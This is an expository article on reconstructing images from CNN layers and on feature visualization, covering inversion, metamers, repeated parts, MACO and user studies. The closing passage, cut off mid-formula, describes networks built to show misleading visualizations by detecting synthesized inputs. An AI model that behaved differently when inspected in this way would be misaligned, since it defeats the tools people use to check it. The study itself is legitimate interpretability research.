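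Without a penalty, the search could return any image that produces the right code. Suppose that a layer outputs only the mean of two pixels, and that the original pixels were (2, 0). The pairs (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all have the correct mean, so they are all pre-images of the code. The smoothness penalty selects (1, 1), which is not the original. In a real network, the set of pre-images is far larger, and which one the search returns depends on the penalty and the initial noise. When Mahendran and Vedaldi made the penalty much weaker, the search still matched the codes very accurately, but the images barely resembled photographs.

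### From a fuzzy photograph to scattered parts

Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted every layer of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5) followed by three fully connected layers (fc6 to fc8). The table gives the average error for 100 photographs. An error of 100% would mean that the reconstruction's code is as far from the target code as the codes of two different photographs typically are from each other.

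| Layer | Receptive field, in pixels | Error | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 10.0% | Almost the original |
| conv3 | 99 | 14.4% | Faithful but less sharp |
| conv5 | 163 | 25.7% | Recognisable but fuzzy |
| fc6 | Whole image | 18.6% | Similar parts in a new composition |
| fc8 | Whole image | 8.5% | Loose sketch with some recognisable parts |

The error is lowest for the last layer, where the picture resembles the original least. This is possible because the error measures the difference between codes, not images. The last layer's 1,000 responses constrain the image's roughly 155,000 pixel values much less than the first layer's hundreds of thousands do. The errors also depend on the smoothness penalty, which Mahendran and Vedaldi made 100 times as strong for conv5 and later layers as for conv1. With the weaker penalty, the error for conv5 was 12.6%.

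The arrangement of parts in reconstructed images changes most visibly between the convolutional and fully connected layers. After conv5 and a final pooling step, AlexNet still has a 6 by 6 grid, so a response's place in the grid indicates where a feature lies in the image. The first fully connected layer combines the whole grid into 4,096 numbers with no spatial order. Reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from fc7 and fc8 contain several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes.

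Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, found the same progression in VGG-16. They ran the search several times, starting from different noise each time, to see which features of the image stayed the same. For a late convolutional layer, the reconstructions of a spoonbill, a wading bird, differed slightly in the position of its legs. For the second-to-last fully connected layer, they contained several birds or parts of birds. Reconstructions of an abstract pattern kept its general texture, but the corners, edges and colours were in different places each time. Some objects were also larger than in the original, such as a monkey's eye that was enlarged by about 20%.

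To check whether scattered reconstructions were just the result of poor searches, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran 24 searches in AlexNet for each of 24 photographs. The searches for the same photograph reached nearly the same error, except with the strongest smoothing. They also tested whether AlexNet gave each reconstruction the same label as the original. With suitable smoothing, the labels matched more than 80% of the time in most cases. They concluded that the deepest layers treat the original image and a number of scrambled parts as equivalent.

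The evidence is weaker for the deepest layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the strongest smoothing there because it made the pictures easier to interpret, but repeated searches agreed least at that setting. For these layers, they relied mainly on matching labels. Two images can have the same label but quite different codes, so "equivalent" here means only similar enough for classification.

### Predicting the photograph instead

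Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate network for each layer of AlexNet to reconstruct the ImageNet training photographs from that layer's activations. Training reduced the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels, while AlexNet stayed fixed.

Training with squared error makes the inversion network predict an average. Suppose two equally common photographs share a code, and a given pixel is 0 in one and 10 in the other. Predicting 0 gives a squared error of 0 or 100, averaging 50, while predicting 5 gives 25 either way. In general, the best prediction is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the code, weighted by how common they are. The prediction is sharp where these images agree and blurred where they differ.

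Images predicted from the convolutional layers looked much like the originals, with less fine detail at greater depth. The pixel error roughly doubled between conv5 and fc6, but even the predictions from fc8 showed the right colours and large objects in roughly the right places. Dosovitskiy and Brox noted that Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions, by contrast, were sharper but had completely lost colour and position in the higher layers.

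They also estimated how much of the loss comes from training AlexNet to classify. To do this, they trained AlexNet's layers together with the inversion network to reproduce the image. The combined network recovered images much better from the deeper layers, and almost perfectly from conv5. Its images from the fully connected layers were still somewhat blurred, because these layers hold too few numbers to describe every pixel. Much of the blur in the original predictions therefore results from what AlexNet learned to discard, not from the size of its layers.

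A learned inverse can also add content that the code does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained some inversion networks on older, hand-designed features computed from greyscale images. The reconstructions often had green grass and blue sky anyway, because the network had learned which colours usually go with such scenes. In other cases it produced the wrong colour or left the area grey. A learned inverse could fill in arrangement in the same way. If the code of the face with swapped features contained only "eyes, nose, mouth", the inverse would probably produce a normal face.

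### Why the two methods disagree

The two results are compatible if the last layers retain a trace of position that has little effect on the overall match between codes. Take an image with two pixels, a on the left and b on the right, and a layer with two responses:

s = 10 · (a + b)

t = 0.1 · (a − b)

The first response measures how much is present, and the second, much weaker, indicates the side. If the original image is 1 0, its code is (10, 0.1). The table compares three images that the search might consider, using a smoothness penalty with β = 2 and a weight of 0.01:

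| Image | Code | Error in the code | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 (original) | (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 1 | (10, −0.1) | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 0.0104 |
| ½ ½ | (10, 0) | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |

Moving the object to the wrong side adds almost nothing to the total, and splitting it into two fainter copies gives by far the best result. A search would therefore lose the position, although the code contains it exactly. An inversion network can learn to amplify the weak response, because the pixel errors during training depend on which side the object is on, however small t is. The rule a = s/20 + 5t and b = s/20 − 5t recovers both 1 0 and 0 1 perfectly.

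If the layer had no response t, both methods would fail, but in different ways. The search would still return one possible image, with the object on either side or on both. The inversion network would return the average of the training photographs that had the same amount of content. If 70% of those photographs had the object on the left, it would predict 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right for every image, which might look like a recovered position. Comparing reconstructions of two images that differ only in the object's position would reveal the error, because the predicted object would not move.

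One of Dosovitskiy and Brox's experiments supports this explanation for fc8. They set the five largest class scores to zero and reconstructed images from the remaining 995 with little loss of quality. Most of the recoverable information therefore lies in the scores of classes to which the network assigns low probabilities. In fc6 and fc7, however, they removed the weaker half of the active responses and set the rest to a single value, and quality fell only slightly. The toy example probably fits these layers less well, because their information does not depend mainly on weak responses.

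Mahendran and Vedaldi consider collecting many different pre-images more useful than predicting an average for studying what a layer leaves undetermined. Averaging blurs together the alternatives that separate searches show individually. But a search may also return alternatives that a more sensitive comparison of codes would rule out.

### Measuring how codes change when an object moves

Measuring the last layers' outputs can settle whether they retain position, without reconstructing any images. In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) cut 200 objects out of photographs and placed each one at every possible position on a white background of 224 by 224 pixels. This gave 2 million images with objects 125 pixels wide and 4.5 million with objects 75 pixels wide.

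They first compared the codes of images of the same object in different places, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for codes that point in the same direction. Then, for each object, they trained a linear classifier to determine from the code whether the object was in the left or right half of the image, and another for the top or bottom half. A classifier that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The results for the larger objects were:

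| Layer | Similarity to the code with the object at top left | Left or right | Top or bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, fc6 | 0.830 | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | 0.949 | 99.5% | 89.6% |
| AlexNet, fc8 | 0.918 | 98.4% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-50, last layer | 0.945 | 99.2% | 88.9% |

Two codes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.918 still differ by about 40% of that length. Cosine similarity can also hide a change if all the codes share a large constant component, a problem that Bruintjes and colleagues avoided by using correlation. The classifiers' results confirm that the differences are systematic and support Dosovitskiy and Brox's finding that even AlexNet's last layer retains information about position.

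The result for ResNet-50 is more surprising because its last layer comes after global average pooling. Information about position must therefore have survived as differences between channels, which can happen when zero padding marks the border. A plain white background makes this easier because nothing but the object affects the responses. Each classifier also handled only one object, and many of its test images were probably only a pixel away from a training image. The high accuracy shows that the layer's activations change consistently when a particular object moves, but not that the network has a general code for position.

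Lee and colleagues also tested networks that Zhang had modified to blur before downsampling. Ordinary networks had a grid pattern in their similarity maps, so a shift of a few pixels could change the code noticeably. Blurring removed or greatly reduced this pattern but had little effect on the overall similarity between distant positions. Aliasing therefore explains the small-scale fluctuations but not why the code still depends on position over larger distances.

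In a third experiment, Lee and colleagues added and subtracted AlexNet's codes for images of strawberries in different places, then turned the results into pictures with a learned inverse that Dosovitskiy and Brox had developed. In one case, they subtracted the code for the top two strawberries from the code for all three. If the codes represent each strawberry's location separately, only the one at the lower left should remain.

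This worked for fc6, apart from a noisy background. For fc7 and fc8, the picture had an extra strawberry at the lower right, where neither original image had one. Adding two codes instead gave the expected three strawberries for fc6 and fc7, but for fc8 the one at the top left disappeared. Other objects gave similar results, consistently correct for fc6 and less reliable for the later layers.

AlexNet wasn't trained to make codes add up in this way, so the success with fc6 is good evidence that this layer represents several locations at once. The failures with fc8 are harder to interpret because, even without any arithmetic, the learned inverse turned the fc8 code of three strawberries into a picture of at least four. The layer may retain the approximate position of a single object but not the layout of several similar ones, or the learned inverse may be unable to recover that layout. The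 first possibility would matter for the altered face, because recognising the swap requires knowing the relative positions of the eyes and mouth.

### Metamers, or matching images without a prior

Mahendran and Vedaldi's search produces scattered but recognisable parts partly because it penalises unnatural images. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues left out this penalty in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). They took the word "metamer" from the study of perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. A *model metamer* is an image that produces almost the same responses as a given photograph at one stage of a network.

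Feather and colleagues started from noise and adjusted it until the network's responses to it at a chosen stage matched those to the photograph. They accepted the result only if the two sets of responses were much closer than those to two random photographs on three different measures, and if the network gave both images the same label. In a network without shortcuts around the matched stage, all later stages must match too, because each stage computes its responses from the previous one. Earlier stages may still differ.

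People then saw the metamers and chose from 16 categories, so guessing would give about 6% correct. For all ten ordinary networks in the first experiments, people were worse at recognising metamers from deeper stages, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages. The networks recognised the same metamers as accurately as they recognised the original photographs. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no consistent pattern.

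Changing the training or the search had different effects:

| Change | People's recognition of late-stage metamers |
|---|---|
| Training without labels | Still close to chance |
| Training on repainted photographs | No clear improvement |
| Training against adversarial examples | Much better, but below that of photographs |
| Training with random changes of the same size | No comparable improvement |
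| Adding a smoothness penalty to the search (AlexNet) | Better, but less than with adversarial training |

The repainted photographs came from Geirhos and colleagues, so a network's preference for shape over texture does not guarantee that its activations determine a recognisable object.

Resistance to adversarial examples does not fully explain the improvement. Among 25 networks trained for such resistance, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how resistant a network was and how well people recognised its metamers. They also compared two versions of AlexNet that were about equally resistant. One had filters that reduce aliasing, and the other had a first stage of filters modelled on the visual cortex. People recognised metamers from the version with reduced aliasing more often. One possible reason is that aliasing can make fine noise look like larger structures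 after downsampling, so the search can match a code with patterns that people cannot interpret.

Metamers with no recognisable parts provide little information about arrangement, but they show how strongly a reconstruction depends on the images a method considers. Suppose a noise image and a photograph of a dog have the same code. A learned inverse would return the same dog-like picture for both, because it was trained only on photographs. The code identifies the dog if the input must be a photograph, but not if it can be any grid of pixels. The arrangement of a natural scene can therefore be recoverable from a layer's responses when the input is known to be a photograph, even though many unnatural images give the same responses.

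People's failure to recognise a network's metamers also shows that they perceive images differently from the network, and some of that difference is specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that other networks usually could not recognise the metamers that people could not recognise. If all the networks had discarded the same information, they should have recognised each other's metamers.

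### Reconstructions from newer encoders

More recent studies have inverted encoders, networks that compute general-purpose image features. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, reconstructed 64 ImageNet photographs from the activations of VGG-19 and two newer encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP. They used a search like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, but usually adjusted the weights of an untrained convolutional network that generates the image, rather than the pixels directly. This network serves as the prior because it tends to produce smooth structures before noise.

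Onoo and colleagues tested how much spare information the codes contain by adding random noise to them before the search. In the lower layers of VGG-19, the reconstruction still had a correlation above 0.9 with the original pixels even when the noisy code's correlation with the original code was only 0.3. A correlation that low requires noise with about ten times the variance of the code. The lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP gave similar results.

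Such layers tolerate so much noise because their responses contain redundant information about the image. One layer that Onoo and colleagues inverted in VGG-19 has about 800,000 responses for an image with about 150,000 pixel values. Each pixel influences many responses, so random errors largely cancel in the search for one image that fits them all. This advantage shrinks in deeper layers. In a small comparison of eight correctly and eight wrongly classified photographs, the codes of the correctly classified photographs tolerated more noise, especially in the later layers.

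A pixel correlation above 0.9 means that the large-scale arrangement survived, because moving large parts of a photograph would normally lower the correlation well below that. Smaller changes are still possible, since swapping the eyes and mouth of a distant face might alter only a small fraction of the pixels and barely change the correlation. Onoo and colleagues did not test such rearrangements, so their results do not directly show whether the parts of an object stay in place.

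In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP2. They report that encoders trained on image-based tasks retain significantly more information about the image than those trained on other tasks, such as matching images with captions. They also found that rotating the codes (mixing their components without changing their length) changed the colours of the reconstruction predictably. Image information includes colour, texture and fine detail as well as layout, so a better reconstruction doesn't necessarily mean that an encoder better represents how parts fit together.

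Visual anagrams are stronger evidence that arrangement survives in these encoders, though they involve no reconstruction. SigLIP and DINOv2 classified both pictures correctly in most pairs, so their final codes must have retained enough of the arrangement to tell the two apart. SigLIP did better than DINOv2 even though it learned from captions, and training on captions tends to preserve less image information, according to Allakhverdov and colleagues. An encoder can evidently discard much of an image's detail and still keep the arrangement that identifies the object.

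### What a reconstruction can prove

A reconstruction that shows the altered face with its mouth on top is good evidence that the layer retained the swap. The evidence is stronger if moving the features back to their normal places in the input also moves them back in the reconstruction, since the prior is the same in both cases.

A jumbled reconstruction doesn't show whether the layer or the search lost the arrangement. To show convincingly that the layer lost it, researchers would need to find two natural-looking images with different arrangements and nearly the same code, and confirm that a classifier can't detect the small difference that remains between the codes.

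The output may depend on arrangement even if two such images have exactly the same code, and therefore the same output, because other differences between the images may offset the effect of arrangement. Suppose a "flamingo" score adds 2 points for every beak and 2 more if a beak is attached to a head. A normal flamingo with one beak scores 4, and so does a picture with two loose beaks, but detaching the normal flamingo's beak would lower its score to 2. A scattered reconstruction may likewise match the original because it contains extra copies of a part.

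The output may not use the information a middle layer retains, but the last layer's responses are the class scores. If an object's position can be recovered from fc8, AlexNet's last layer, moving the object must change at least some of the scores. The predicted label may not change, and much of the recoverable information in AlexNet lies in the scores of unlikely classes, which rarely affect the label.

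Researchers have to change a property to find out whether the label depends on it. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple. AlexNet labelled the original "pomegranate" with a probability of 0.93, a green version "Granny Smith" with 0.99, and a blue version "croquet ball" with 0.96. The reconstructions from fc8 had the right colour each time, which showed that the layer retained colour, but only the changes in label showed that the classification depended on it.

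## Why synthesized feature images repeat parts

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that feature visualizations often repeat the same pattern across the image. An image made for a "dog" class might contain a dozen overlapping snouts. The repetition often comes from the quantity that the search maximizes, which adds up responses over many positions. The repeated snouts alone therefore don't show that the network ignores how many snouts a dog has and where they belong.

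### Five possible objectives

The search works much like the one for reconstructing a photograph, but instead of matching recorded responses, it makes a chosen response as large as possible. *Feature Visualization* lists five choices. Here z(c, i) is the response of channel c at position i, and a unit is one channel at one position:

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Unit | z(c, i) for one channel and one position |
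| Channel | Σ z(c, i) over all positions |
| Layer | Σ z(c, i)² over all channels and positions |
| Class score | The score before the softmax |
| Class probability | The probability after the softmax |

Most of the images in the article come from the channel objective. The layer objective, known as DeepDream, strengthens whatever the layer already responds to.

Maximizing a class's score and maximizing its probability can lead to different images. Suppose that "dog" and its only rival both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Raising the dog score to 6 gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, but so does lowering the rival's score to −2, which adds nothing dog-like to the image. This is the usual explanation for why class scores give better images than probabilities. *Feature Visualization* also suggests that optimizing through the softmax may be harder.

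### Why summing over positions rewards copies

The rise detector from the two-peak example shows the effect of the channel objective. Suppose it runs on a ring of eight pixels with values between 0 and 1. The response at the third position is highest when the third pixel is 0 and the fourth is 1. No other pixel affects it, so the visualization shows a single step up. Maximizing the whole channel means maximizing the sum of all eight responses. The row 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 gives a sum of 1, while 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 gives 4, the maximum. The best image for the channel therefore contains four steps up, although each response depends on only one.

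The same happens with larger patterns. Since the responses are equivariant and local, copies that are far enough apart each add the same amount to the sum, except for border and sampling effects. A pattern that needs a space of 56 × 56 pixels fits into a 224 × 224 image 16 times, so filling the image with copies adds 16 times as much to the sum as one copy would.

Class scores behave similarly in networks that end in global average pooling, because the score is a weighted sum of channel means. A second flamingo raises the "flamingo" score about as much as the first. Copies raise the class probability less once it is already high. If the rival class's score stays at 2, raising the dog score from 6 to 8 increases the dog probability by less than 0.02. In older networks with fully connected layers, every position has its own weight, so whether a copy raises the score depends on where it appears.

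A single-unit objective confines the pattern to one receptive field, but parts can still repeat inside the field. Consider a filter that tolerates different distances between a car's windows and wheels:

car = max(0, windows in rows 1 and 2 + wheels in rows 3 and 4 − 1)

A window above a wheel gives an activation of 1, and two windows above two wheels give 3. The image that maximizes the activation therefore has too many parts, even though the filter requires windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the deepest layers, where one receptive field can cover the whole image, such repetition can fill much of the picture.

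### What random shifts add

*Feature Visualization* attributes the fine-grained noise of unconstrained searches partly to downsampling, which creates checkerboard patterns in the gradient. A common remedy is jitter, which shifts the image by a random amount before each step. Patterns that raise the response at only one alignment then tend to cancel out, while those that raise it at many alignments build up.

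Mahendran and Vedaldi express jitter as an average over all the allowed shifts. For a single unit, equivariance turns this into an average over positions:

average of z(i; T x) over shifts T = average of z(i − s; x) over distances s

where T moves the image s places. A single-unit objective with jitter is therefore a channel objective over a small neighbourhood. If the rise detector's input can shift by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places, an image with one step up averages at most 1/4, while an image with alternating 0s and 1s averages 1/2. Jitter can thus make copies worthwhile even when the target is one unit.

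When the search maximizes the sum of a whole channel on a ring with no downsampling, jitter has no effect because shifting the image doesn't change the sum. Jitter matters when a layer keeps only every second position, because without it the search can increase the sum by placing the responses exactly on the sampling grid. Averaging over both alignments of the grid removes this advantage. Mahendran and Vedaldi describe jitter as counteracting the downsampling in a network's early layers. With jitter, their image for AlexNet's "tree frog" score had larger and crisper structures.

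Jitter makes the search less sensitive to small shifts of the whole image, but it does not rearrange the parts. *Feature Visualization* combines shifts of up to 16 and then 8 pixels with rotations of up to 5 degrees and scaling of up to 5%. For two parts 60 pixels apart, the rotation can move one relative to the other by about 5 pixels, and the scaling can change their distance by 3. These settings favour images that still activate the feature when the spacing varies a little, but the changes are much too small to swap an eye and a mouth.

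### Three channels with the same best image

A repeated pattern shows that repetition is enough to produce a high value of the objective. It does not show that the network ignores the arrangement of parts. To see why, take a column of eight positions with its ends joined, where each position holds a window (W), a wheel (O) or nothing (–). Three channels respond as follows:

ordered = max(0, window[i] + wheel[i + 1] − 1)

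reversed = max(0, wheel[i] + window[i + 1] − 1)

any = window[i] + wheel[i]

The ordered channel is the earlier filter for a window directly above a wheel, and the reversed channel requires the opposite order. The last channel responds to either part on its own. The table gives the sum of each channel's responses, with the columns written from top to bottom:

| Column | Ordered | Reversed | Any |
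|---|---|---|---|
| W O W O W O W O | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| W W W W O O O O | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| W O – W O – W O | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| O W – O W – O W | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The alternating column in the first row gives all three channels their highest possible sum, so an observer who saw only this image could not tell whether a channel requires windows above wheels, requires wheels above windows, or ignores order. The last two rows, which each contain three pairs separated by gaps, distinguish the channels. Reversing the pairs lowers the first channel's sum, raises the second's, and leaves the third's unchanged.

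A single-unit image would distinguish the ordered and reversed channels, because the best image for each contains one pair in the order that channel responds to. It would not always identify a channel that ignores order. If a unit in such a channel covers two positions, a search might return a window above a wheel, although a wheel above a window would give the same response. Showing that the unit ignores order requires several different images for it.

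### Searching for different images that excite the same unit

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, developed a method for finding such sets of images. They took the idea from two kinds of cell in the visual cortex. A simple cell responds to stripes of a certain width and orientation only when the stripes lie in the right place. A complex cell responds to the same stripes wherever they lie, a property called phase invariance. The usual model of a complex cell adds the squares of two filter responses. If the filters are offset by a quarter of a stripe cycle, their responses are cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the phase of the stripes, and

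cos² φ + sin² φ = 1

so the sum is the same for every phase.

Ordinary feature visualization can miss a complex cell's tolerance to phase. An imperfect complex cell whose response stays above 80% of its maximum at every phase still responds slightly more to one phase than to the others. When Cadena and colleagues ran six ordinary searches on a model of such a cell, four ended at the same image. Someone looking at that image might mistake the cell for a simple cell.

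Their method instead optimizes a batch of images together, maximizing

Σ y(xᵢ) + α · Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ · min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term is the unit's total response to the images. The second favours images that look natural according to a separate model of photographs. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, so increasing it forces all the images apart. The average distance would work less well, because it could be large even if half the images gathered at one phase and half at the opposite phase. For real networks, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum.

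The distance compares responses in the preceding layer position by position, so two images can count as different just because their stripes lie in different places. *Feature Visualization* instead compares the images' Gram matrices, which do not record where features lie. Moving a pattern does not increase this measure of difference, so the approach is better suited to finding different textures or objects. For example, one image in the article seemed to show that a unit detected the tops of dog heads, with both eyes visible. But some varied images for the same unit had no eyes, and a photograph of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture also excited it. The unit therefore seems to respond mostly to fur. The first image had made the arrangement of a head look more important than it was, whereas repeated parts encourage the opposite mistake. Optimizing images to differ can also add irrelevant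 features, including eyes.

In VGG-19, Cadena and colleagues found some units that respond to a texture regardless of its phase, and others that respond to a pattern only in a particular place. One texture unit responded to a dark grid whatever the position and orientation of its lines. A shape unit in the same layer responded to a circular feature in the lower half of its receptive field, even when the feature's colour and size changed. Units in the same network with random weights had much less of this tolerance to variation, so training had produced it.

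To measure phase invariance, Cadena and colleagues synthesized a texture twice as wide as a unit's receptive field, maximizing the unit's average response to every possible crop. They then divided this average by the response to images made for the unit alone. The ratio stayed high for texture units and dropped for shape units. Maximizing the average over all crops is nearly the same as maximizing a whole channel, so the test also shows how the repeated pattern in a channel's image can hide a unit's dependence on arrangement. For example, one unit responded to a circular pattern at the top right of its receptive field with rays pointing to the bottom left. The texture made for it looked like slanted edges, without the circular pattern.

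ResNet-50 had far fewer phase-invariant units in comparable early layers. For almost all of its units, crops of the best texture did not resemble the images made for the unit alone. Cadena and colleagues suggest that this difference could explain why VGG features work better for style transfer. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that residual connections ruined style transfer even in networks with random weights, where the invariance could not have been learned. The result also concerns small patterns. A unit in the layer with the dark-grid detector covers only 24 pixels, so its phase invariance does not determine whether VGG-19 relates an eye to a distant mouth.

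### Caricatures and the arrangement of a given image

The objectives so far do not start from a particular picture. A caricature does, and exaggerates whatever a layer detects in it. Let Φ₀ be the layer's responses to the original picture, with any negative values set to zero, and Φ(x) its responses to the new image x. Mahendran and Vedaldi maximize the inner product of the two, which multiplies each pair of corresponding responses and adds up the results:

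⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ = Σ Φ(x)[c, i] · Φ₀[c, i]

This is closely related to the error used for reconstruction, because

|Φ(x) − Φ₀|² = |Φ(x)|² − 2 · ⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ + |Φ₀|²

Reconstruction penalizes overly strong responses through the term |Φ(x)|². A caricature leaves that term out, so stronger responses are always better, and the search needs a limit on pixel values so that it doesn't just raise the contrast.

Whether a caricature preserves arrangement depends on whether the comparison keeps positions separate. Suppose that the original picture has a window at the second of four positions and a wheel at the third, each giving a response of 1. The table compares the inner product above with a pooled version that first adds up each channel's responses:

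| New image | Window channel | Wheel channel | Position by position | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Same places, stronger responses | 0 2 0 0 | 0 0 2 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Window and wheel swapped | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Two windows above two wheels | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 | 4 |

With the position-by-position comparison, swapping the parts reduces the value to zero, and extra copies add nothing because the original had no response in those places. The search can raise the value only by strengthening the parts where they are. With the pooled comparison, swapping the parts changes nothing, and extra copies can raise the value as much as stronger responses do. A pooled caricature of an ordinary car could therefore have scattered or repeated wheels even if the layer recorded the car's layout perfectly.

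In deep layers, even the position-by-position comparison keeps only a coarse layout. If neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, small movements within that distance may hardly affect the inner product. Changes inside a large receptive field can still affect it if a channel in the layer detects the order of the parts.

### Fixing the frequencies and optimizing the phase

Fel and colleagues wanted to produce clear images for recent networks without a learned model of photographs, which can add its own content. Their method, MACO, uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (which determines where its peaks fall). *Feature Visualization* had already optimized images in this form, but allowed both magnitudes and phases to change. For a vision transformer, the earlier method produced images with far more fine detail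 than photographs have. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and optimizes only the phases.

Fixing the magnitudes leaves most of the layout undetermined. Shifting or reversing an image changes the phases but not the magnitudes (for shifts, if pixels that leave one side return on the other). For example, the rows 0 1 3 0 and 0 3 1 0 have the same magnitudes, although the 1 and the 3 are in the opposite order. Whether a mouth appears above or below the eyes therefore depends on the phases, which the search can change freely.

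However, fixed magnitudes limit repetition because they determine how closely an image matches shifted copies of itself. The match at distance d is the sum of x[i] · x[i + d]. In 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1, this sum is 4 both for d = 0 and for d = 2, because the pattern repeats every two pixels. In an exactly repeating image, every wave that does not fit the repetition has a magnitude of zero. The average magnitudes over photographs have no such zeros, so MACO cannot produce a perfect tiling. It can still produce several copies that differ in size, contrast or spacing.

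MACO's random crops probably also encourage repeated parts. At each step, the method adds noise and enlarges a random crop that covers about 25% of the image on average. To score well on most crops, the image needs evidence for the class in many places. Removing the crops from the version without transparency, described below, raised the class score from 5.05 to 8.18 but made the images less like photographs. Fel and colleagues did not count repeated parts, so the effect on repetition is an inference from the objective.

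MACO also adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel over the search and makes pixels with low totals transparent, to help viewers ignore unimportant regions. This changes how the image looks but not the result of the search. It cannot reliably select one of several equally effective copies, since all of them may have equally large gradients.

MACO images fit their intended classes better than images from the older method. When images were synthesized for a version of ResNet, VGG-16 assigned the intended class to 90% of the MACO images and 20% of the older ones. Fel and colleagues caution that a realistic image does not necessarily explain the network well. If a network responds to something that photographs never contain, an accurate visualization may have to look unnatural.

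### Using examples from a video game

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a convolutional network that played CoinRun, a game in which the player runs past enemies and saws to reach a coin. Image synthesis failed beyond the first layer, producing only featureless clouds of colour. Changing the jitter, using caricatures and retraining the network on more varied graphics did not help. Hilton and colleagues think the network recognises objects by small groups of pixels, which works within the game but makes its responses to other images unpredictable.

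They therefore collected a few thousand frames from the game. They combined the channels of one layer into a smaller number of features and, for each feature, displayed patches from the frames and positions where it responded most strongly. This avoids unnatural images, but it still treats all positions alike. In CoinRun, the player always appears in the centre, and two small squares in the top left corner show the player's speed, so a feature can mean something different in that corner than it does elsewhere.

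Hilton and colleagues made a second kind of picture to reveal such differences. At each position, they placed a patch from the frame with the strongest response there. The picture for a coin-detecting feature had coins across its right half and white squares in the top left corner, which indicated that the feature also responded when the player was moving right at full speed. The left half was mostly empty because coins never appear there in the game.

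The coins in this picture repeat for a different reason than the parts in a synthesized image. The picture shows the strongest example found at each position, and each patch was selected separately and may come from a different frame. The picture therefore preserves absolute position but not arrangement, and it does not show how objects in the same frame affect each other or whether many coins together excite the feature more than one does.

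Examples from real data can also make it hard to distinguish the cause of a feature's response from something that usually appears with it. In CoinRun, long walls and coins both appear at the end of a level. Suppose a feature's response is 1 for a wall, plus 0.1 if a coin is present. Its strongest examples might then all contain a coin, although the wall accounts for most of the response. Synthesized images can help separate the two if the search works.

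Hilton and colleagues tested their interpretations by editing the network. They removed a feature that seemed to detect saws and ran the network on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels, while other failures hardly changed. When they made the saws invisible, the original network hit them in 32.20% of levels. The feature was therefore important for detecting saws, as the examples had suggested, but the network had other ways of detecting them.

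### How well people can predict a network from these images

If a visualization shows what excites a channel, it should help people predict how the channel responds to a changed photograph. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with channels from InceptionV1 in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different region, and chose the copy they thought would excite the channel more. As a guide, most also saw nine images that strongly excited the channel. Any that were synthesized were made using the channel objective.

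| Images shown as a guide | Online participants | Two experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesized images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Both | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

Guessing would give 50%. Synthesized images helped slightly, but no more than photographs did. Always choosing the copy that left the main object most visible gave 63% without any guide. The researchers had covered the regions whose loss changed the response most and least, so a random choice of regions does not explain the low scores. Performance varied widely between channels, from high for one that responded to a yellow and black pattern to close to chance for many others.

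The task measures whether people can find the most important region of a photograph, not whether they can predict the effect of swapping two parts. A person who correctly identified an eye as the important region could still be wrong about whether the channel's response also depends on a snout beneath it. The study therefore weakens the general case for trusting channel images, but it does not measure how often repeated parts mislead people about arrangement.

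Fel and colleagues used a similar task with 174 participants and class scores from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. People made better predictions with MACO images than with images from the older method, which gave no significant advantage over having no images. The transparent regions made no significant difference. The study had no group that saw photographs, so it is unclear whether MACO images are more useful than real examples.

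### When an image and ordinary behaviour come apart

The image that excites a unit most may also reveal little about how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, demonstrated this by building networks with misleading visualizations. In one, they added a classifier E that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesized image. Two further units use it to choose between a feather detector and a doughnut detector. In simplified form, with k a very large number, the circuit computes

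output = max(0, feather − k · (1 − E)) + max(0, doughnut − k · E)

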